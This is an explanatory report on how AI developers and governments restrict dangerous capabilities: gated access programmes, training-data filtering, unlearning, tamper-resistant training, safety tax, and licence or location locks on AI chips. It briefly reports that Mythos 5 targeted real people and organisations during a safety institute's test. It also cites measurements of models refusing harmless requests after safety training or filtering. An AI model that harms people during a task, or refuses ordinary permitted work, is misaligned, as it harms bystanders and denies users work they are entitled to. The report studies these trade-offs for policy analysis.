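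Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because it would have let in a French engineer living in California and shut out an American on holiday in Paris. The checks in today's verification programme might not establish users' nationality either. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which generally don't show nationality, and a company's application identifies the business and the applicant, but not necessarily every colleague who will use the model.

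American customers therefore lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days under an order aimed at other people. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost only Fable 5's advantage over those models.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. After government approval on June 26, a set of US organisations regained access to it while the public was still waiting for the heavily filtered Fable 5. This was probably because officials could review a short list of known organisations but not the general public. A developer that can't identify its users can obey such an order only by shutting everyone out.

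One suspension is not enough reason for developers to collect proof of nationality from every customer in advance. Doing so could have spared Americans 19 days without two models, but everyone would have had to go through an identity check, and foreign customers would have lost access anyway.

Foreign organisations remained excluded after the order ended. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although Glasswing had admitted members from more than fifteen countries by June. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access, and it still reviews every new Specialized application with the government.

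### The case for giving defenders more

Proposals in 2025 used the term "differential access" for giving defenders more capable AI than the public gets. OpenAI and Anthropic defend their programmes with much the same argument:

1. Models that are good at finding and exploiting flaws will soon be widely available, including to attackers.
2. Defenders who get such a model early can fix many flaws before that happens.
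3. A developer can tell defenders from attackers.
4. Approved users won't let attackers use their access.
5. Early access reaches the defenders who need it, including small ones.

The first premise is hard to dispute. OpenAI predicted in February that many providers would soon offer capable cyber models, some of them open-weight, and the engineer who gave up on Claude easily found another model that would help.

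Glasswing provides some evidence for the second. Developers had patched the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw before Anthropic announced it. But for many other flaws, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove what it knew, and withheld the details until a fix was in place. Flaws were being found faster than they were fixed. A head start protects only the systems that someone patches in time, so finding flaws much faster doesn't necessarily improve security by as much.

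#### Can developers identify defenders?

An identity check establishes who someone is but reveals little about what they intend, since a criminal may have a genuine passport. The check still has some value because it gives investigators a name and makes it harder for banned users to return.

A professional record is better evidence because few attackers have spent years earning accreditations and public credit for reporting flaws. But a developer that relies on a record also turns away honest people who haven't had time to build one. The third premise therefore probably holds for established organisations but is weaker for individuals and new firms. Anthropic's tiers fit this pattern, since individuals can't get beyond Defense Access.

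#### Will access leak?

Even if every approved user is honest, someone could steal an account or bribe an employee. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing members filled all 25 places in its new tier, 5,000 people would have access to Mythos with the fewest restrictions. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking that access in a given year. (This rate is invented, and the calculation treats leaks as independent.) The chance of at least one leak during the year is

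1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 39%

Because access may leak, it matters how much damage a leak can do before someone stops it. Keys that expire after seven days limit how long a thief can use them. A developer can also close a compromised account, whereas it can't recall stolen model weights. Retained records help the developer notice when activity on an account becomes unusual. This is the best argument for making defenders give up some confidentiality, and it is strongest for the highest tier.

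Approved users can also cause harm without any leak. The AI Security Institute is about as trustworthy as an applicant could be, yet Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations in the institute's test. Vetting users does not prevent a model from doing this.

#### Do small defenders benefit?

Glasswing began with some of the world's largest technology companies. That was a reasonable place to start, because a flaw that Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes no longer threatens the small businesses that install the update. But a small business also has its own website, passwords and badly configured servers, and Microsoft's updates won't secure those.

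The programmes were slow to reach small defenders. Individual researchers and small security teams could not apply for direct access to a Mythos model until October, six months after Glasswing began. Individuals can now get access to at least the lowest tier. Mythos Preview was to cost participants $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) once their credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8.

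Anthropic has also tried to reach them without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a finished result, such as a patch or a security alert. The company therefore began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product for enterprise customers, and working with security companies to build the model into their tools. It also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

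A clinic that buys one of these tools can benefit from Mythos without submitting identity documents, and an attacker who buys the same tool can't ask it for an exploit. These tools may well be better than an access programme for defenders who mainly need patches. They are less useful to someone like the engineer, who wanted to test whether an attack would work against a particular product and then check that it no longer did.

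## Capability removed from the model itself

An access programme works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, where it can check who is asking, read the requests and close accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machine without a filter, because the filter is a separate program from the weights. The developer can't see their requests or recall their copy. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the AI research group EleutherAI of its own experiments, argues that suppressing knowledge in a finished model is plausibly effective only when people use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

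Developers of open-weight models therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, and they have more reason to because these models trail the best closed ones by only months. They can leave the knowledge out of the training data, remove it after training (unlearning), or train the model so that the knowledge is hard to put back. These methods can make the model less useful to its owner, who in this case is anyone who downloads it. A virologist whose questions Fable blocks can apply for access to Mythos, but an application can't restore knowledge that is missing from a model she has downloaded.

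### Leaving text out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict vast amounts of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all of the text and some without documents about dual-use biology. Their filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, they also tried a milder version, in which a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

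O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to bioweapons work but fairly harmless in itself. In one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On MMLU, a standard exam with 57 subjects, they showed no loss in the 53 subjects furthest from the filter's target. They also showed no clear loss on tests of common sense and reading.

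The check on harmless biology covers only high-school and college biology. It omits virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for judging whether the filter hits its target, but the check then misses the fields where legitimate users have the most to lose.

The questions in WMDP-Bio give a better idea of that loss. One sample question asks which viral vector (a modified virus that carries genes into cells) works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist needs to know. In the original version of the test, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions concern viral vectors. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test, acknowledges that vectors have significant benefits for gene therapy, but judges that wide public access to information about them is unlikely to be of much value. The researchers therefore count it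 as a success when a filtered model gets such a question wrong, even though the error makes the model less useful to a gene therapist who downloaded it.

Anthropic researchers tried something similar with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing, while the model kept its beneficial capabilities. The 33% refers to the model's margin above guessing, so the drop in accuracy itself can be much smaller. On a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 34% to 31% would count as a 33% reduction. The headline result also doesn't include a separate figure for neighbouring fields such as virology or toxicology.

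#### Filtering words instead of documents

A more precise filter can reduce the damage to neighbouring fields. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data, so an article about farming could lose a sentence on disease and keep the rest. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous content.

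The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They were slightly worse at biology and no worse in other subjects. Among filters that removed equal amounts of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering whole documents did. A biologist would therefore benefit from token filtering, but a doctor, who stands in for the virologist here, would lose almost all of the model's medical ability with either method.

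A filtered model may also give no sign that it lacks the knowledge. When asked everyday health questions, some of these models gave mostly coherent but false answers, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. If a model refuses, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. Rathi and Radford taught the models to refuse medical questions, and the models trained with token removal learned this better than an unfiltered model did. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so a crude filter can cause false refusals as well as a loss of knowledge.

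#### What commercial developers leave out

OpenAI filtered the training data for the open-weight model it released in 2025, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card cited by Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this part of their work. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Without those details, users can't tell whether a model lacks knowledge because its developer filtered it out or because the model is simply weak in that area.

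### Biological models trained without viruses

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text, left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The model therefore lacks data that would be useful to scientists who study tomato viruses, as well as to those who study Ebola. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so it is unclear how much less useful the model is to these scientists.

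To find out what such filtering does, they trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change what a protein does. Such predictions help people design vaccines, but could also help someone make a virus more harmful. They scored each model by the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements.

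In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, leaving out viruses lowered the correlation by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements. The correlation barely changed on the 186 non-viral sets. Averaged over all 217 sets, the drop would have been only about 0.018, and the safeguard would have seemed to barely affect the model's performance.

The loss also varied widely among viruses, and it was greatest where the model had been most useful rather than where the danger was greatest. For retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, the correlation fell by 0.342, probably because the unfiltered model had performed best on them. This was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by 0.018. In a separate test of how well the models predict viral sequences, most of the loss fell on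 viruses that infect humans but aren't on the study's list of pathogens of concern.

Virologists also lose more from filtering as models get larger. Between the smallest and largest models, the unfiltered version improved by 0.196 on viral mutations and the filtered version by only 0.071, while both improved by about 0.23 on non-viral mutations. An HIV researcher using a filtered model would miss most of the benefit of the larger model.

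Narrower filters could keep the model useful to some of these researchers. For a model with 650 million parameters, leaving out only viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the training entries, while the broadest filter removed 4.8%. The narrow filter still caused about 63% as much loss in predicting viral sequences as the broadest one. But the loss mostly affected the removed virus families, so a developer worried about human pandemics may be able to leave tomato viruses in the training data.

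*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues for narrow restrictions like these, which would leave the vast majority of biological data easy to get. It also recommends that a deliberative process, rather than each developer alone, determine which data are dangerous. This would help the downloader, who currently has to accept whatever limits the developer chose.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each of their protein models only once, and the model family is relatively weak on viral proteins to begin with. Their tests measure predictions, so they don't show how many weeks a vaccine project would lose.

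### Unlearning after training

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so other researchers try to take knowledge out of a finished one. The team behind *The WMDP Benchmark* proposed a method that later papers test in a version called RMU. It works in three steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity when it is told that it is a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism, and again when it is told that it is an expert.
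2. Train the model further on text about the subject, pushing its activity in the direction of the novice's.
3. At the same time, penalise any change in its activity on ordinary Wikipedia text.

The paper gives percentage scores by subject for two models, before and after unlearning both biological and cyber knowledge. Guessing scores 25%.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
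|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 57 subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Zephyr's overall score fell by 1.5 points, but in virology it ended up no better than guessing. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a loss that large in one subject would lower the overall score by only about half a point. The stronger model, Yi, lost 38 points in computer security and 15 in general computer science.

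The virology in MMLU is introductory, and the paper says that the method "unlearns too much". One reason is that the researchers used Wikipedia as the text to preserve, so nothing in the training specifically protected harmless virology. They had collected harmless biology papers for that purpose, but found that the method worked better when the text to preserve was clearly different from the text to unlearn. Otherwise the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose.

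The keywords were also broad, and those for computer security included "malware analysis" and "penetration testing". Anthropic's later scheme for Fable classes malware analysis as benign, so this method targeted work that even a deliberately cautious filter is meant to allow. The researchers were more careful with chemistry and didn't apply unlearning to it, because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the damage to general ability.

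They suggest that a developer could give approved users, such as defenders who need the missing knowledge, access to the original model through an API. That may work for a hosted service, but it doesn't help someone who depends on the downloadable version, because publishing the original weights would defeat the purpose of removing the knowledge.

More recent research still tends to measure lost capability by the overall score. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both propose new unlearning methods, and on this benchmark both measure what the model retains by its accuracy on MMLU. A method could do very well on that measure and still leave the model with no knowledge of virology. Reporting the neighbouring subjects separately, as the 2024 paper did, takes only one more row in a table.

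### Training that resists later changes

Unlearning by itself doesn't stop someone with the weights from training the knowledge back in. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called TAR to prevent this. TAR repeatedly simulates an attempt to retrain the model on the dangerous subject, then adjusts the weights so the attempt fails. As in unlearning, a second objective is meant to preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

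Most of the retraining attempts in the tests failed, but the model also became noticeably worse at everything else. The table shows Llama-3-8B's MMLU scores, excluding the subjects related to each kind of danger.

| Knowledge removed | No safeguard | Unlearning only (RMU) | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 67.3% | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| Chemical | 68.2% | 67.6% | 56.5% |
| Cyber | 68.2% | 66.8% | 60.7% |

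TAR lowered scores by an average of 10.6 points, compared with about 1.2 for unlearning alone, so nearly all of the general loss came from making the removal durable. Guessing scores 25%, which means the biological version lost about 30% of the model's above-chance score. The table leaves out related subjects, so these losses affect people such as lawyers and historians, and any loss to virologists is additional.

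The paper's abstract describes the method as "preserving benign capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with those scores, though the results section describes a trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because it had damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities in earlier tests.

Resistance to retraining can also make a model less useful to people who download it to train it further on their own data, a loss that an exam doesn't measure. If a vaccine company tried to teach a TAR-protected model about the viruses it studies, the protection would probably hinder the company just as it hinders an attacker, because it responds to the subject of the training, not who is doing it.

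A determined person who holds the weights may restore or work around what the developer removed, but the delay and expense still offer some protection. O'Brien and colleagues argue that computing power is a minor obstacle compared with assembling good material on a dangerous subject, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. This argument is weaker for protein models, since most of the relevant data is public. An expense that deters an amateur attacker would also deter a small university laboratory.

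#### Two versions of one model

Another approach could avoid some of this by producing two versions of a model. During training, the developer confines dual-use knowledge to a small part of the parameters. It can then remove that part from the public version and give the complete version to people it trusts, as Maiwald and colleagues explain. Anthropic has worked on a method called GRAM that also aims to control access, but describes it as early research. The company hasn't tested it at the scale of its best models or used it in any Claude model. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

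Even if removing the capability works, a virologist who needs the complete model would again have to go through an access programme. The developer would also have to run the complete model on its own computers, since anyone who received the weights could copy them.

### When safety training lowers general ability

Teaching a model to refuse can also make it worse at unrelated subjects, such as mathematics, an effect researchers call a safety tax. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Training these models to reason had made them less safe. Further training on examples of refusals restored much of the safety but lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in one model and 14.64 in another.

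Safety examples that include reasoning also caused a significant loss of capability. The paper conjectures that examples written by a closely related model do less damage, but safety also improved less in the case that suggested this.

*SAVeR²* (2026) gives the tax a simple definition. Let J(before) be a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(after) its performance afterwards. The change is

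Δ = J(after) − J(before)

and a negative Δ is a tax.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as inevitable. That seems too strong, since the survey itself describes methods that reduced the loss, although a slight one remained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, and another that, during safety training, froze the parameters most important for reasoning. The loss of about 15 points is better read as the result of one crude training method than as the usual effect of safety training.

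#### Steering a model while it runs

An experiment from September 2026 suggests that a safeguard can leave a model's mathematical ability nearly unchanged. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) did not change the model's own parameters, but trained a small add-on that changes its behaviour while it runs. The training documents showed an AI acting on a set of written principles and contained no harmful requests. The researchers also trained a second add-on on similar documents about careful work, with no ethical content, and subtracted its effect so that mostly the effect of the principles remained.

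In the main test, on a model with 4 billion parameters, the add-on made the model much better at resisting attempts to talk it into harmful answers over several turns. The model lost little or no general knowledge or mathematical ability, but it got somewhat worse at coding and using tools. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 10 to 18 percentage points.

These results don't contradict the *Safety Tax* findings, because the models and training methods were different, and the mathematics test uses school-level word problems, which might not reveal a loss of more advanced reasoning. Most people would probably notice a smaller rise in refusals than the one measured, because XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench use prompts that are meant to sound dangerous. A security engineer would notice the rise more, because their ordinary questions do sound dangerous.

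Whoever runs the model can also adjust the add-on's strength. A hosted service could keep it low for most customers and raise it in sessions that its monitors have flagged, which would spare the mathematician and limit refusals mostly to people whose work looks suspicious. Anyone running downloaded weights would control the setting, so the add-on can't replace removing knowledge from an open-weight model.

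## Chips that need a licence or a location check to run

A developer can't take back an open-weight model once it is released, but whoever downloads it still needs chips to run it, and training a powerful new model takes thousands of them. Only a few companies design suitable chips, so some researchers and lawmakers want to put safeguards on the chips themselves. The owner who could lose out is then whoever bought the chips.

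Most of these safeguards would help the US government enforce its export controls, so they target smugglers and buyers who evade the rules. These people aren't necessarily attackers, since a smuggled chip may end up running a shop's chatbot, but the controls exist partly to prevent misuse. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, lists cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the dangers of powerful AI in irresponsible hands.

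### Caps, checks, switches and licences

In political arguments, "kill switch" can mean almost any control on a chip. It helps to separate four things:

- A performance cap makes a chip slower at some or all kinds of work.
- A location check tells someone roughly where a chip is, but doesn't stop it.
- A remote off switch lets someone else stop a chip by sending it a command.
- An offline licence is a permission, limited by time or amount of use, that the chip checks for itself. Without one, the chip stops or slows down.

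The difference between an off switch and an offline licence matters most when communication breaks down. A chip with an offline licence eventually stops because no new permission arrives, while one with a remote off switch keeps running because it never receives the command to stop. The licence is therefore a deadman mechanism, which disables a device unless someone renews its permission in time. The deadman handle on a train similarly applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

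| Control | What the owner loses in normal running | What the owner loses when it fails | Status for AI chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance cap | Speed on the capped work | Speed on work that the cap wasn't supposed to cover | On sale |
| Location check | Some privacy and staff time | Time spent answering a false report that a chip has moved | In use |
| Remote off switch | Independence from whoever holds the switch | The whole chip, if someone stops it by mistake or breaks into the system | Nvidia says its chips have none |
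| Offline licence | Staff time and any unused allowance | The whole chip, until a valid licence arrives | On paper |

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, limited the performance of its H20 chip so that export rules would allow its sale in China.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into a chip, each of which checks for current authorisation. Despite the title, this is a licence rather than a remotely operated switch. A location check can also be combined with a control that stops the chip if it is in the wrong country. This creates a geofence, which restricts the owner much more than the check alone.

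### Graphics cards that mined at half speed

The best-known case of a chip maker limiting what buyers could do with their hardware is the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in February 2021. Miners of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, earned money by having their computers perform huge numbers of calculations, and they were buying up cards that Nvidia had designed for gamers. The new card detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed roughly in half. That May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards, under the label Lite Hash Rate (the hash rate is the speed of mining). Cards that people already owned kept their full speed.

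A limited card did about half as much mining as an unlimited one. Miners could still look for older cards or buy the mining processors that Nvidia had begun to sell. These processors had no display outputs, so miners couldn't later sell them to gamers.

People who only played games lost nothing, because games ran at full speed. But a gamer who mined overnight to help pay for the card lost income, and the card was worth less second-hand to miners.

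Cards remained scarce despite the limit and sold well above list price for the rest of 2021. Supply improved in 2022 as cryptocurrency prices fell, and Ethereum stopped using mining that September. Prices might have been even higher without the short-lived limit, but a general chip shortage and large swings in cryptocurrency prices make its effect impossible to isolate.

Lite Hash Rate shows that a hardware limit can make a chip less useful to lawful buyers without clearly helping the people it was supposed to protect. It wasn't a safeguard against misuse, though, since miners weren't trying to harm anyone.

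Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, suggests that an offline licence would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the chip wouldn't have to tell one kind of work from another. A cap on AI training would have to recognise training, and might slow a scientific simulation that uses similar arithmetic. When a licence fails, though, the owner loses all use of the chip, while a miner with a limited card could still play games on it.

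### Checking where a chip is

The most widely discussed location check uses a ping. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

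Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the server gets the chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 300 km away. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 km, which can't rule out that the chip is in a forbidden country 500 km from the server.

A fast reply can prove that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply is inconclusive because a busy network or an indirect cable also causes delay. An honest owner with a poor connection may therefore struggle to show that its chips are in the right place. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, puts their accuracy at about 50 miles. By the formula, that accuracy requires a reply within about half a millisecond, so the server has to be close by.

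Estimates of the cost of location checks vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET's preferred system also includes physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, which may explain part of the difference.

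CSET concludes that location checks would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, goes further and argues that location tracking doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

The chip buyer's main loss is that someone else keeps track of where the chip is. CSET recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location, even after it changes hands. A buyer would presumably have to report moving chips to another site or selling them. CSET would have an independent organisation run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, which could also reassure a buyer who doesn't want a supplier to handle the data.

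#### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has a tool that can do much of this, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and signal delays.

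Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional until November 30, 2026, when the company announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States, this time expressly to combat smuggling. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), so the main burdens on a neocloud are staff time and disclosure.

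A legally operating neocloud in Singapore now has to prove where its chips are, while an American competitor doesn't. If the software makes a mistake, the chips keep working and the company's customers needn't notice anything. But the company may have to answer questions or accept an inspection, and its next order could suffer if Nvidia isn't satisfied.

### What an offline licence would do

CNAS proposed a stronger control, a security module in each data-centre AI chip that would stop the chip from running without up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. CNAS compared this to the licence key that unlocks commercial software.

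Researchers at RAND, another American think tank, also described offline licensing in 2024. Petrie credits the idea to the CNAS and RAND researchers and sets out a simple version:

1. A regulator issues a digitally signed licence for one particular chip, with an allowance of clock cycles (the steps in which a chip works).
2. The chip checks that the licence is genuine and that nobody has used it before.
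3. The chip works normally and counts down its allowance.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it has another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, so it would last about 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip. A regulator could issue larger licences, or several at once.

In normal use, the owner would spend time applying for licences and renewing them. Petrie expects owners could automate most of this, and points out that large companies own most AI chips and can handle the reporting. A university laboratory with 16 chips would have less help. The regulator could also ask where the chips are and what they are for, which some companies would rather not reveal.

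A chip would lose the rest of its allowance whenever it powered off. If the power failed the day after a renewal, the owner would lose nearly a week of permitted use. Unless the owner had another licence ready, the chip would sit idle until the regulator replied. Some versions would also make a chip destroy itself if it detected physical tampering, so a false alarm during a repair would destroy the chip.

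Petrie would also like to add licensing to chips already in use, by updating their firmware (the built-in software that controls a device). A government could compel the update, or owners might have to accept it to keep their warranty or favourable status for future purchases. This would be a bigger imposition than Lite Hash Rate, which applied only to new cards. A company that had paid for an unrestricted chip would then need a regulator's permission to switch it on.

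#### Proposals for more flexible control

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader system, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in *Interim Report*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a separate processor on the device that would let a chip's owner make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Two countries that distrust each other could use it to check that both were keeping an agreement on AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses limiting how many chips an owner can link together, which would affect someone training a large model much more than someone running a small one.

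All of these remain proposals, although many of the parts exist. CNAS cites the iPhone, whose hardware prevents owners from installing unauthorised apps, and says some commercial products already have hardware operating licences. But it warns that existing security features weren't designed to withstand a well-resourced opponent with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough.

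#### What a buyer might gain

A licence could also benefit the chip's owner. Stolen chips would soon stop working, so thieves would have less reason to take them. More importantly, a government might approve sales that it would otherwise forbid, because it could later decline to renew the licences.

For a company in a country with a lot of chip smuggling, the realistic alternative to a locked chip may be no chip at all. Anthropic made a similar comparison to defend its broad filter on Fable 5. The argument is convincing only if the sale would otherwise have been forbidden, so it doesn't apply to an American buyer, who could have had the same chip without the lock.

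### When permission expires by mistake

Nobody has run a large fleet of AI chips on offline licences, so the best evidence about failures comes from other products whose permission to run had a time limit.

On August 12, 2008, companies using a recent update of VMware's ESX software couldn't start their virtual machines (simulated computers, many of which can run on one physical server), even though their licences were valid. VMware had accidentally left in code that made test versions expire on that date. Machines that were already running continued to run, and VMware released a fix within about a day, but until then anyone who had shut a machine down for maintenance couldn't restart it.

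Similarly, Oculus Rift virtual reality headsets around the world stopped working on March 7, 2018, because Oculus had let a certificate expire. The certificate was used to verify part of the headset's software, which wouldn't run without it. The fault also affected the usual update system, so owners had to download and install the repair themselves. Oculus, which belonged to Facebook, offered affected customers $15 in store credit.

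In both cases, customers who had done nothing wrong all lost the use of a product on the same day. A regulator that licensed AI chips could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by letting one of its own certificates expire. Repair could also be difficult. If the licensing firmware were at fault, owners would need a way to install new firmware on chips that would not run.

Petrie's design would avoid some of this. Its licences expire after a set number of clock cycles instead of on a date, so chips with different workloads would run out at different times, and owners could hold licences in reserve. A data centre also has engineers on duty, unlike most headset owners. But a chip whose licence ran out would halt in the middle of its work, while VMware's fault did not stop machines that were already running.

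Neither case shows how often such failures would happen, because many products depend on expiring licences and certificates, and people remember the few that fail spectacularly.

### Counting lost chip-days

An invented example shows which failures an owner should worry about. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and renews each licence monthly. Each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing, and a failure costs one day's use of one chip. The company loses

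10,000 chips × 12 renewals × 0.1% × 1 day = 120 chip-days a year

That is about 0.003% of the 3.65 million chip-days available, which hardly anyone would notice.

If every licence runs out on the same day, the licence issuer is offline all that day, and the company has no spares, the company loses 10,000 chip-days, as much as it would lose in 83 years of ordinary renewal failures. Even if this happened only once a decade, the average loss would be 1,000 chip-days a year, over eight times the loss from ordinary failures.

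Spreading renewals evenly over the month would reduce the damage from an outage. Licences for about 333 chips would expire during the day, and those chips would sit idle for half a day on average, for a loss of about 170 chip-days. If every chip had a spare month's licence, the company would lose no chip time.

But spare licences also weaken the safeguard, because they would keep a chip running for another month after the regulator had decided to stop it. A regulator that wants to be able to stop a chip within a week therefore can't give its owner a month's protection against an outage. Because of this weakness, Petrie suggests that regulators might demand proof that an owner has used its old licences before issuing more.

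The simple count also understates the loss when chips work together. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results continually, so one stopped chip can hold up the rest. Suppose all 10,000 chips are training one model, and each failed renewal pauses the work for ten minutes while the operator switches to a spare chip. With renewals spread over the month, 120 separate pauses a year would add up to 20 hours, or about 8,300 chip-days. Renewing all the chips at once would reduce each month's ten or so failures to a single pause and the yearly loss to about 830 chip-days, but a one-day outage could then stop the entire fleet.

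A company that trains large models therefore has to choose between frequent small interruptions and a rare but very expensive one, while a company that runs many small, separate jobs can spread out its licence renewals and rarely have to think about them.

### Nvidia, China and the fear of a hidden switch

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify the location of advanced AI chips. In late July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and demanded documents about alleged vulnerabilities in its H20 chip, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips*.

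Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied to both sides in an August blog post. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes it as an effort to reassure regulators and the public. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain kill switches or back doors (hidden ways into a system), and argues that they never should. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

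1. A built-in means of disabling a chip is a single point of failure.
2. Hackers and hostile governments will look for that point.
3. Nvidia's chips run in hospital scanners, air-traffic systems and other equipment that people depend on.
4. Forcing chip makers to add such a weakness would therefore put the public at risk and reduce trust in American technology.

Nvidia's post cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned the programme. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company does not object to optional software that the user controls.

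Chinese buyers have a further reason to worry, even if no switch exists. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's leaders may fear relying on foreign technology that someone could cut off in a crisis. An offline licence would make that fear reasonable, since an American regulator could stop the chips by not renewing their licences. Buyers in friendly countries might worry too, after the export-control order of June 2026 cut foreign customers off from two Anthropic models overnight. Adding a lock to get Washington's approval for a sale could therefore lead the customer to buy from someone else.

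#### The supporters' answer

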